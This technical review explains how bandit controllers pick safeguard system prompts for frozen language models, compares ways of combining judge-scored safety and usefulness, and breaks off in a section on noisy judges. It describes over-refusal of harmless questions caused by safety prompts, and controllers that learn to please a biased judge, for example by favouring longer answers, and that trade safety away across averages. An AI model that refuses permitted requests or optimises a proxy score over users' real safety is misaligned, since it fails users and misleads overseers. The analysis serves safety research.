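# Learning which safety prompt to use from live feedback, and the risk of optimising against a noisy judge

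## How a program can learn which safety prompt to use

A system prompt is text that the operator of a language model puts before the user's message. It can change the tone, length and substance of the answer. Operators often use system prompts for safety, with a few sentences instructing the model to refuse dangerous requests, ask what the user has in mind, or offer something harmless instead. A safeguard prompt is a system prompt written for this purpose, or a method for rewriting one.

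The simplest approach is to put the same safeguard prompt in front of every request. In 2026, several research groups proposed keeping a set of safeguard prompts, or a set of ways to revise one, and letting a small learning program, called the controller, choose which to use. A judge, usually another model, scores the answers for safety and quality, and the controller shifts towards the prompts whose answers score well. The language model itself stays unchanged.

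### Why one fixed prompt errs in both directions

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, measured how often models refuse harmless questions and comply with harmful ones. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions around shared verbs, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They tested eight small open models on these questions, with and without a safety prompt. Meta's official prompt for Llama 2 raised llama-2-chat's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%, but prevented no harmful answers because the model had already complied with none of the harmful questions without it. With a shortened version of the same prompt, mistral-instruct-v0.1 still complied with 55% of the harmful questions, down from 65%.

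Newer evidence suggests why this happens. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrowed a tool from psychology, signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. With $z$ converting a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

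$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A high $d'$ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones; a low $c$ means that the model refuses easily. Across 13 models, prompts that stressed refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.302 and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553, and every model moved in the same direction. The kind of prompt had a much weaker and less consistent effect on $d'$. More precise wording did not help much either: it lowered $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363 while $d'$ stayed near 2.4. (Three of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among them, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mostly on the ten open-weight models.)

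If $d'$ is held at 2.4, the two averages imply that going from the answering prompts to the refusing ones raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A single prompt therefore gives everyone the same balance between answering unsafe requests and refusing safe ones. The prompts add little information about when to be strict, so a controller can improve on that balance only if it has such information about the request.

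Prompts can also change the kind of response a model gives. In the same experiments, prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%, and prompts that asked for limited safe help raised the rate of such help from 2.8% to 6.8%. A set of safeguard prompts can therefore vary in the kind of response they ask for as well as in strictness.

An operator could retrain the model instead, but *Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining is expensive and that safety requirements keep changing. A request may be acceptable in a research tool and out of place in a product for children, and new kinds of abuse appear after training has ended. It is hard to train one set of weights to follow all these norms, whereas an operator can swap a prompt between two requests. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) adds that a company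 that reaches a model only through its provider's interface cannot edit the weights at all. However, prompts have only a weak effect on a model's behaviour. The refusing prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tried raised the overall refusal rate only from 15.5% to 20.8%.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a user, who may or may not be a frightened parent, asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a ten-year-old. The controller has three safeguard prompts. The strict prompt tells the model to refuse anything that could enable harm. The clarifying prompt tells it to ask about the situation first. The bounded-help prompt tells it to give general safety information without operational detail. One round runs as follows.

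1. The request arrives, and the controller turns it into a list of numbers that describe its topic, how risky the wording looks, and perhaps which product it came from.
2. The controller picks a safeguard prompt, say the clarifying one.
3. The model reads that prompt and the request, and writes an answer.
4. The judge gives the answer two scores between 0 and 1, say 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for usefulness.
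5. The controller combines the scores into one number, here the plain average of 0.75, and updates its estimate of how well the clarifying prompt does on requests like this.

Each safeguard prompt is called an *arm*, after the levers of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The description of the request is the *context*, and the combined score is the *reward*. A *bandit* is a learner that repeatedly picks an arm and receives only that arm's reward, and a *contextual bandit* also uses the context to choose. The controller therefore gets no information about how the strict prompt would have done on the paracetamol question. Its estimates may be wrong, so it sometimes has to try prompts that currently look second-best, which is called *exploration*. Using the prompt that currently looks best is called *exploitation*.

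Exploration has a price, and *regret* measures it. Write $\mu_t(a)$ for the average reward that prompt $a$ would earn on request $t$, $a_t$ for the prompt the controller chose and $a_t^{*}$ for the best one available. Over $T$ requests the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\mu_t(a_t^{*}) - \mu_t(a_t)\big].$$

If the controller picks the clarifying prompt, which averages 0.75 on this request, when bounded help would have averaged 0.85, the round adds 0.10 to its total regret. A good learner's total regret still grows, but more and more slowly, so its average regret per request shrinks towards zero. The rewards are the judge's scores, so a controller with almost no regret has learned to pick prompts that the judge scores highly, which may or may not be the same as serving users safely.

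### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The simplest way to explore is to pick a random arm on a small, fixed share of requests and the arm that looks best on the rest. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes this method and a more efficient one, the upper-confidence-bound rule. The learner tracks each arm's average reward so far and a margin of error around it, then picks the arm with the highest sum of average and margin. An arm can be picked because it has done well, or because the learner has tried it so rarely that it might still turn out to be good.

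Invented numbers make the rule concrete. Let the margin be $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the controller has used the prompt.

| Prompt | Times used | Average reward | Margin | Average + margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Clarifying | 25 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Bounded help | 16 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The strict prompt has the best average, but the rule picks bounded help. If the answer scores only 0.45, the average for bounded help falls to 0.61, its margin to 0.24, and its total to 0.85, so the rule picks the clarifying prompt next. If the clarifying prompt's true average is 0.66, about 26 more uses lower its total to 0.80, level with the strict prompt. Each use of a weaker prompt reduces the uncertainty about it, and the controller uses that prompt only as often as needed to do this. Working versions choose the margin more carefully.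 Li and colleagues note that with a suitable margin, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

One average per prompt is too coarse when requests differ. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a prediction from the context. If $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the request together with the arm, the learner picks the arm $a$ with the highest

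$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is a linear prediction of the reward, with weights $\hat{\theta}_a$ fitted to the arm's past results, and the second is the margin. The matrix $A_a$ accumulates the contexts in which the learner has already used this arm, so the margin is wider for less familiar kinds of request. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the learner explores. A controller of this type can learn to be strict about one kind of question and relaxed about another if the numbers in $x$ differ between the two. A description based on wording could easily miss the difference, as the paired questions about capturing people and capturing moments show.

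### Bandits, reinforcement learning and frozen policies

A bandit treats each choice as finished once it receives the score. In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) distinguish bandits, which rely on immediate feedback, from full reinforcement learning, which also deals with states that the learner's actions change. A state is whatever the learner knows when it makes its next choice.

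The difference matters when a controller may revise the prompt several times for one request, as in SafeCtrl-RL. Each revision produces a new answer and new scores, and the next revision starts from those. Imagine that a quick fix earns 0.5 now and 0.5 on the next attempt, while a thorough rewrite earns 0.3 now but prepares an answer worth 0.9. A bandit prefers the quick fix. A reinforcement learner estimates the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

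$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the state that follows and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one further attempt, the rewrite is worth 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11 and the quick fix 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The price of this foresight is more training, since the learner has to find out where its actions lead as well as what they earn.

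The controller that Zhang and colleagues built can keep learning while in use, updating its estimates after every answer it serves. Orme and colleagues trained theirs beforehand, for five million steps, and then fixed it. Their controller still uses live scores to choose the next revision and stops once the scores are high enough, but the rule that connects scores to revisions no longer changes.

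A controller that explores on live traffic will sometimes choose a poor prompt for a real user's request, so Zhang and colleagues also consider a warm start, in which the controller first learns from logged requests. They also acknowledge that people might manipulate a controller that keeps learning in deployment. A frozen controller is safe from that slow manipulation, but it keeps any mistakes it learned in training and cannot adjust when users find a new attack.

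### Where the method came from

The contextual bandit became a practical tool on news sites. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on more than 33 million recorded events from the front page of Yahoo. The arms were articles, the context described the reader, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

Researchers applied learning programs to prompts about a decade later. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts for classification and for changing the style of a text. The prompts that scored best were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet they kept much of their effect on other language models. So a prompt can score well for reasons its wording doesn't reveal, and an operator who lets a program write safeguard prompts freely may not be able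 to check them. RLPrompt searched for one prompt to suit a whole task, while a method called TEMPERA later edited the prompt for each query at the time of use, according to *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025).

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) traces work on safety prompts to the "self-reminder" of 2023, a reminder in the system prompt that made models more resistant to attack. Zheng and colleagues then optimised such a prompt automatically. They treated it as adjustable numbers instead of words, and tuned the numbers so that the model's internal representation of harmful requests moved towards refusal and that of harmless requests moved away from it. When they started from Llama 2's prompt, compliance with one standard set of harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. The method still produced one prompt for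 all requests, and tuning it required access to the model's internals.

The controllers of 2026 combine the two lines of work. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) used bandits to choose how to rewrite a question so that the model would invent fewer facts. Fixed rewrites did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Bandits without context generally beat fixed rewrites, and contextual bandits did best on nearly all of the 13 benchmarks. These results support choosing case by case, but they come from factual questions, where an answer key exists. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to safety using a fixed pool of 90 system prompts, and Orme and colleagues did so using repeated revision.

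### What the judges see

Nobody can count safety the way Yahoo could count the clicks it wanted, so the controller depends on a judge. Four kinds of judge are in use.

A guard model is a classifier trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It takes the request, the answer or both, and returns a label or a probability. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "safe" as their safety score. A reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers. It takes the request and the answer and returns a single number for quality, which Zhang and colleagues use as their usefulness score.

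The judge can also be a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. It sees only the text the operator gives it. Orme and colleagues have Gemini 2.0 Flash grade coherence, relevance and a list of harms. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the answer, so that the system prompt could not bias the judge. However, a judge that hasn't been shown an instruction cannot check an answer's claim to have followed it.

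The fourth kind of feedback comes from users. Bouneffouf and Feraud (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models*, distinguish explicit ratings from implicit signals of engagement. Unlike any automatic judge, users know what they wanted. However, they often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, and someone who asked for help with a crime will presumably give a high rating to an answer that helps.

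All four return a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for the *true value*, the safety or usefulness that the operator cares about. The gap between them has two parts:

$$\text{proxy score} = \text{true value} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

*Noise* is error that averages out over many answers. If a judge's scores scatter by 0.2 around the correct score, their average is typically off by about 0.02 over 100 independent answers and about 0.002 over 10,000. Averaging does not remove *bias*, such as a judge adding 0.05 to the score of every long answer. A controller that relies on that judge will come to favour prompts that make the model write longer answers than necessary, however many answers are scored.

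Asking the same judge again can reduce noise but doesn't remove bias. Gupta and Tanwisuth had their judge label every answer three times under reworded instructions. The labels agreed fairly well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.747, but Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that all three versions may share systematic errors. One human rater labelled 105 answers from the three frontier models and agreed with the final automatic labels on 72 of them (68.6%). This was a small check, and the rater may also have been wrong. Most of the disagreements concerned limited safe help, which a well-chosen safeguard prompt is often meant to produce.

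## Theory: combining safety and helpfulness in one reward

The judge returns two scores for each answer, but a bandit can rank its prompts by only one number. The paracetamol example used a plain average, but combining the scores differently can change which prompt the controller uses. The four relevant designs are a weighted sum, a weighted product, a safety gate, and a rule that maximises usefulness subject to a minimum level of safety.

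Three invented safeguard prompts make the designs easy to compare. Assume for now that each prompt earns the same scores on every request.

| Prompt | Usefulness $u$ | Safety $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Permissive | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Suppose the operator requires a safety score of at least 0.93. The permissive prompt fails, and the balanced prompt is the more useful of the other two. A good reward should therefore lead the controller to choose the balanced prompt.

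### The weighted sum

The simplest reward is

$$r = w\,u + (1-w)\,s,$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on usefulness. Zhang and colleagues use this reward and let something outside the learner set $w$, such as a product policy or a child-safe mode. Their controller estimates usefulness and safety separately, so the operator can change $w$ between two requests without retraining anything.

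No value of $w$ makes the balanced prompt the best choice, because it beats the strict prompt only if $w$ is above 0.25 and the permissive prompt only if $w$ is below 0.167. As $w$ rises from zero, the best choice switches from strict to permissive at about 0.205, where both earn 0.890 and the balanced prompt earns 0.881.

On a graph of safety against usefulness, the balanced prompt lies slightly below the straight line joining the strict and permissive prompts. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a ruler onto the points from above, at an angle set by $w$, and choosing the first point it touches. Whatever the value of $w$, the ruler touches the strict or permissive prompt before it reaches the balanced one.

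All three prompts are on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other option is at least as good on both scores and better on one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) cites proofs that a weighted sum cannot reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that if the whole front curves inwards, only its two endpoints can maximise the sum. An operator who tunes $w$ by hand will then see the controller switch abruptly from one extreme prompt to the other, and might wrongly conclude that the pool has no useful prompt in between.

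Equal weights don't make the two scores equally important. Usefulness varies by 0.35 across the three prompts and safety by 0.09, so a plain average depends mostly on usefulness, and the permissive prompt scores highest, at 0.875. The operator could rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the pool. This moves the weight at which the best prompt changes from $w = 0.205$ to $w = 0.5$, but the balanced prompt still never wins, because rescaling doesn't lift its point above the line between the other two.

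Small differences in score can still matter. If the safety score is the fraction of answers that are safe, the permissive prompt, at 0.90, produces ten times as many unsafe answers as the strict one, at 0.99. Scores from reward models are also harder to interpret because they have no natural zero. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the training data equally well. The operator has to map the scores to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping changes what a given $w$ means.

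### The weighted product and its sharpness

Orme and colleagues multiply the scores instead. With $q$ for quality, which here plays the part of usefulness, their reward is

$$r = q^{\alpha\beta}\, s^{(1-\alpha)\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the weight that goes to quality and $\beta$ is the sharpness (they use 0.6 and 10). The product has a clear advantage at the extremes. An answer that is perfectly useful and completely unsafe still earns $w$ under a weighted sum, but it earns nothing under the product.

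Orme and colleagues argue that the product stops a gain in one score from compensating for a deficiency in the other. This is too strong, as the logarithm of the reward shows:

$$\log r = \beta\,[\alpha \log q + (1-\alpha)\log s].$$

The bracket is again a weighted sum, this time of logarithms. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a 1% rise in quality makes up for a fall of about 1.5% in safety, whatever the value of $\beta$. The balanced prompt does no better than before. The strict prompt scores highest when $\alpha$ is below about 0.15, and the permissive prompt scores highest when $\alpha$ is above it.

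Because $\beta$ multiplies the whole bracket, it changes the gap between two fixed outcomes but not which one ranks higher. An answer with quality 0.9 and safety 0.6 gets a reward of 0.77 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 10$. An answer that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.80 and 0.11, so it ranks higher at both values of $\beta$.

However, a bandit learns each prompt's average reward, which does depend on $\beta$. Let $z = q^{\alpha}s^{1-\alpha}$ be the combined score, so the reward is $z^{\beta}$. For example, a steady prompt might produce answers that always have a combined score of 0.8, while a variable prompt produces answers that score 0.95 or 0.5 with equal chance.

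| Sharpness $\beta$ | Steady prompt | Variable prompt (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.30 |

The variable prompt overtakes the steady one between $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 4$, and at $\beta = 10$ it earns almost three times as much reward. At that setting, a fall in the combined score from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the reward by only about 0.11, because the reward was already close to zero, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.49. A steady prompt would need a combined score of 0.89 to match the variable one. So a high $\beta$, which Orme and colleagues chose in order to punish moderate safety deficits, also makes the controller tolerant of occasional bad answers as long as others are excellent.

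Whether this is a fault depends on how the system uses the answers. Variety helps if the system generates several and keeps the best. With two independent tries, the better answer from the variable prompt averages 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the steady prompt, and with three tries the best answer averages 0.89. Orme and colleagues' loop is close to this case because it keeps revising until an answer scores high enough. A high $\beta$ then suits the task if the judge can recognise the better answer.

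If the controller instead sends its first answer straight to the user, the variable prompt would give half of all users an answer with a combined score of 0.5, and at $\beta = 10$ the controller would still choose that prompt. In such a system, $\beta$ should stay near 1 or below, where the reward favours steady prompts.

### The safety gate

A gate sets the reward to zero when an answer is not safe enough:

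$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \min_k m_k \ge \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $m_k$ is the answer's safety score for harm $k$, such as violence or hate, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Orme and colleagues add such a gate to their product and give 0.8 as an example of $\theta$. The minimum matters because an average would let a perfect score for hate make up for a poor one for violence.

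In the three-prompt example, a gate at 0.93 makes the controller choose the balanced prompt, which no choice of weights could do. The gate cuts the permissive prompt's reward to zero, and the product with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the balanced prompt 0.75 and the strict prompt 0.66. With the gate at 0.8, all three prompts pass and the controller chooses the permissive one.

This success depends on a prompt earning the same scores every time. But a gate acts on individual answers, and their scores vary. Suppose the permissive prompt averages 0.90 for safety because 90% of its answers score 1 and the rest score 0, and the balanced prompt averages 0.94 because 94% of its answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Then 90% of the permissive answers pass the gate, and the average reward is 0.82 for the permissive prompt and 0.73 for the balanced one. The controller goes back to the permissive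 prompt, although 10% of that prompt's answers are unsafe.

Orme and colleagues compare the gate to constrained reinforcement learning, in which unsafe actions are unavailable. They conclude that their controller cannot trade safety for quality, which is true within a single answer but not over many. An answer that fails the gate only earns zero reward, and enough good answers make up for it. The operator can prevent this trade by withholding every answer that fails the gate, or by separately limiting how often a prompt may fail.

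A gate also gives an answer that just misses the threshold the same zero reward as a thoroughly dangerous one. A learner that starts with only failing prompts therefore cannot use the reward to identify which is closest to passing.

### A minimum safety level and its multiplier

The fourth design writes the operator's requirement down directly:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[u] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[s] \ge s_{\min},$$

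where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over requests. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on safety, the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$. The controller picks the prompt with the highest

$$L(a,\lambda) = u(a) + \lambda\,[s(a) - s_{\min}].$$

The weight on safety, $\lambda$, rises while average safety is below the minimum and falls while it is above. With the minimum at 0.93, the combined reward is $0.50 + 0.06\lambda$ for the strict prompt, $0.65 + 0.01\lambda$ for the balanced prompt and $0.85 - 0.03\lambda$ for the permissive prompt. The permissive prompt has the highest reward while $\lambda$ is below about 3.89, and the strict prompt has the highest reward above that. At the crossing point, both have a reward of 0.733 and the balanced prompt has a reward of 0.689.

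For any given $\lambda$, this objective is the weighted sum with $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so the balanced prompt loses again even though the multiplier sets the weight automatically.

Each use of the permissive prompt falls 0.03 short of the safety minimum and raises the weight on safety. Once the weight passes 3.89, the controller switches to the strict prompt, which exceeds the minimum by 0.06 and so lowers the weight by twice as much per use. The controller settles into using the permissive prompt twice for each use of the strict one. Average safety then equals the minimum of 0.93, and average usefulness is 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the balanced prompt.

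If the requirement is about the average, this mixture is the right answer. Carlsson, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints*, note that the best policy under such constraints may have to mix several arms. The analysis in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) similarly mixes a promising policy with a known safe action until a cautious estimate of the cost equals the limit.

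Users may see it differently, because two thirds of them get a prompt with a safety score of 0.90, below the stated minimum, and two people who ask the same question can get different treatment by chance. If the operator meant that every user should get a prompt scoring at least 0.93, the multiplier does not enforce that requirement. It recovers the best single prompt only when that prompt lies on the outer edge of the front, which is a matter of luck when the pool is small.

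A small pool of prompts allows a simpler method. The controller can estimate each prompt's safety and helpfulness separately, discard the prompts below the safety minimum, and choose the most helpful of the rest. In the example, this selects the balanced prompt with no weight to tune. Multipliers are more valuable when there are too many options to list, as in training a language model, where these methods were first combined with human feedback.

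### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is trained on annotators' comparisons between answers. When a single comparison has to cover both helpfulness and safety, each annotator must decide individually how much helpfulness justifies a given risk.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. Annotators first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the answers to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness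 and a cost model $C$ for harm, which classes an answer as harmful if $C$ is above zero.

The researchers wanted $C \le 0$ for every answer. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they required only that the average cost stay below a limit, and adjusted a multiplier during training as described above. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. This drop cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also added new attack prompts to the training data from the second round onwards.

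Dai and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. This supports letting the weight move during training. It is weaker evidence that a multiplier can reach trade-offs that no fixed weight can, because they tried nothing between 2 and 5, and a multiplier that settles is a fixed weight from then on.

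Later work has changed the constraint, its enforcement or the training method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and divides the combined training signal by $1 + \lambda$ so that its size doesn't grow with the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three more variants. HC-RLHF requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model frozen and makes the trade-off during text generation, so it is the closest of these methods to a prompt controller.

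### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this weakness of average constraints *safety compensation*: very safe answers to some requests make up for unsafe answers to others. In the paper's example, a model answers two requests, with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. The mixture of permissive and strict prompts works in the same way, because the surplus safety on one third of the requests offsets the shortfall on the rest.

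To test whether this happens in training, they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied that constraint.

Their remedy, RePO, penalises each unsafe answer and gives no credit for surplus safety. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\,\max(C,0)\big],$$

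with an additional term, common in RLHF, that keeps the trained model close to the original one. The penalty weight $\lambda$ only ever rises, up to a cap. The usual theory of multipliers needs some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and Peng and colleagues argue that a constraint on every answer is likely to violate this condition. They therefore treat $\lambda$ as a growing penalty instead of a price that finds its own level.

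Applied to the three prompts, with the shortfall below 0.93 in place of the cost, the same idea gives each prompt a value of

$$u - \lambda \max(0,\; 0.93 - s).$$

The permissive prompt has a reward of $0.85 - 0.03\lambda$, while the balanced and strict prompts stay at 0.65 and 0.50 because both meet the safety requirement. When $\lambda$ exceeds 6.7, the balanced prompt is better than either of the others and any mixture. The strict prompt is no longer rewarded for being safer than necessary. That extra reward had kept the balanced prompt from being the best choice.

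Peng and colleagues trained each of two models with RePO and, separately, with Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96.1% of RePO's answers as safe and 90.6% of Safe RLHF's. On Llama 3.2-3B, the figures were 91.5% and 76.7%. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, because the same cost model was used in training. It rated 72.0% of RePO's answers as safe and 51.2% of Safe RLHF's on Alpaca-7B, and 68.6% and 45.9% on Llama 3.2-3B. RePO was therefore safer by both measures, and the reward model also rated its answers as slightly more helpful than the models' answers before this training. But GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. In practice, a constraint on every request becomes a strong penalty, and training satisfies the constraint only most of the time. Scale matters here too, because RePO multiplies the reward and cost signals by separate factors. Peng and colleagues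 report that setting these factors carefully helps to prevent meaningless text that scores well.

A contextual controller can run into safety compensation even if it never mixes prompts at random. Under a single limit on average safety, it will use the permissive prompt wherever that prompt adds the most usefulness per unit of safety lost. This may be on harmless requests that the strict prompt would have refused, as an operator would want, but it may also be on detailed technical questions, where a full answer is far more useful than a refusal and an unsafe answer does the most damage. Setting a separate minimum safety level for each kind of request limits this problem, but requires estimating safety for each kind.

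### Constraints that hold while the controller is learning

All four rewards define which choices the controller should make once the scores are known. Until then it has to explore, and a warm start makes bad early choices less likely but sets no limit on them.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, set such a limit by comparison with a baseline. They imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to be more than 10% below the revenue its current design would have brought in. For a prompt controller, the baseline would be the safeguard prompt already in use. Let $\mu_0$ be its average reward and $\eta$ the fraction that the operator is willing to lose. The condition is

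$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu(a_i) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

It has to hold after every request, so heavy early losses are unacceptable even if the controller would recover them later.

The learner meets the condition by keeping a budget of reward above the required average. Suppose the baseline earns 0.80 and the operator tolerates a 10% loss, so the required average is 0.72. Each use of the baseline adds 0.08 to the budget. In the worst case, a new prompt earns nothing and reduces the budget by 0.72, so the learner can try one after nine uses of the baseline. If it already has evidence that the new prompt earns at least 0.50, a trial reduces the budget by at most 0.22, and three uses of the baseline are enough. At each request, the learner uses the prompt chosen by the upper-confidence-bound rule, unless a pessimistic estimate of the budget would fall below zero,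 in which case it uses the baseline.

Wu and colleagues proved that for $K$ new prompts and $T$ requests the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\eta\,\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only very slowly with $T$. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound learner already pays the first term. The second is the price of the baseline condition. Halving the tolerated loss doubles that price, but it barely increases with the number of requests, so on a busy service it becomes small relative to the rest. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a cost of about this size. The obvious alternative is to use only the baseline until the budget could absorb any later loss, and then explore freely. This is much worse, because it multiplies the first term by about $1/(\eta\mu_0)$, or 12.5 with the numbers above.

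Later papers adapt the condition. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses a baseline policy that can choose a different action for each context, which suits an operator who already uses different prompts for different products. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the rewards the learner receives instead of their expected values.

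However, a budget lets earlier good answers compensate for later bad ones. After 1,000 uses of the baseline in the example, the controller has built up a margin of 80, enough to allow 111 worthless answers in a row. If the condition applies to a combined reward, the controller can even use the margin from useful answers to allow unsafe ones. Applying the condition to the safety score alone prevents this, but earlier safe answers can still offset later unsafe ones. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) keeps reward and cost separate and can handle several kinds of cost, but its constraints are also cumulative.

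Some systems must stay within their safety limits at every moment, however good their past record. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gives the example of a power grid. In the paper's setting, each action is a list of numbers, and both its loss and its safety are linear functions of that list with unknown weights. The learner starts with a small set of known safe actions and picks from them at random to get a first estimate of the weights. It then counts an action as safe only if it meets the limit under every set of weights still consistent with the data. Among these safe actions, it chooses the one with the lowest possible loss under any of those weights. As data accumulate, fewer sets of weights remain plausible, so the safe set grows.

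How much the safety constraint increases regret depends on where the best safe action lies. If that action satisfies the limit by a margin the learner knows, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without the constraint. If it sits exactly on the limit, the proven bound is $T^{2/3}$, because the learner needs ever more data to be sure that the action is allowed. For a million requests, ignoring constants, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

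This theory only partly applies to a pool of safeguard prompts. In the theory, the safe set can grow because trying one action gives the learner information about similar ones. If the controller treats its prompts as unrelated arms, data on the strict prompt give no information about the permissive prompt, and a prompt outside the initial safe set can never be shown to be safe. Zhang and colleagues describe each system prompt by a list of numbers derived from preference data, which would let the controller learn about one prompt from data on another, but any guarantee would then depend on how accurate the linear model is. The constraint also applies to the average safety of the chosen action, so a prompt that meets it on every request can still produce an unsafe answer.

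## Theory: what a noisy or biased judge does to the learner

The calculations so far assumed that the judge's scores were correct. The controller learns only from those scores, so errors in them can harm it in four ways. Random error slows learning. Bias towards one prompt can make the controller settle on the wrong one. Picking the prompt with the highest average score makes that prompt look better than it is, especially when there are many to choose from. Retrying until the judge accepts an answer lets through more bad answers that the judge mistakenly accepts.

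### Noise makes learning slower

Suppose two safeguard prompts have true average rewards of 0.80 and 0.76, and individual scores scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $n$ ratings of each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.2\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The gap of 0.04 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, when each prompt has about $n = 190$ ratings. A gap half as large would require four times as many ratings, about 770 per prompt.

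A bandit incurs little regret while collecting these ratings. Each use of the weaker prompt adds 0.04, so 190 uses add about 8 in total. More generally, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) explain in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that a learner can discard a weaker arm after using it roughly $\log(T)/\Delta^2$ times, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $T$ the number of requests. Each use adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is about $\log(T)/\Delta$.

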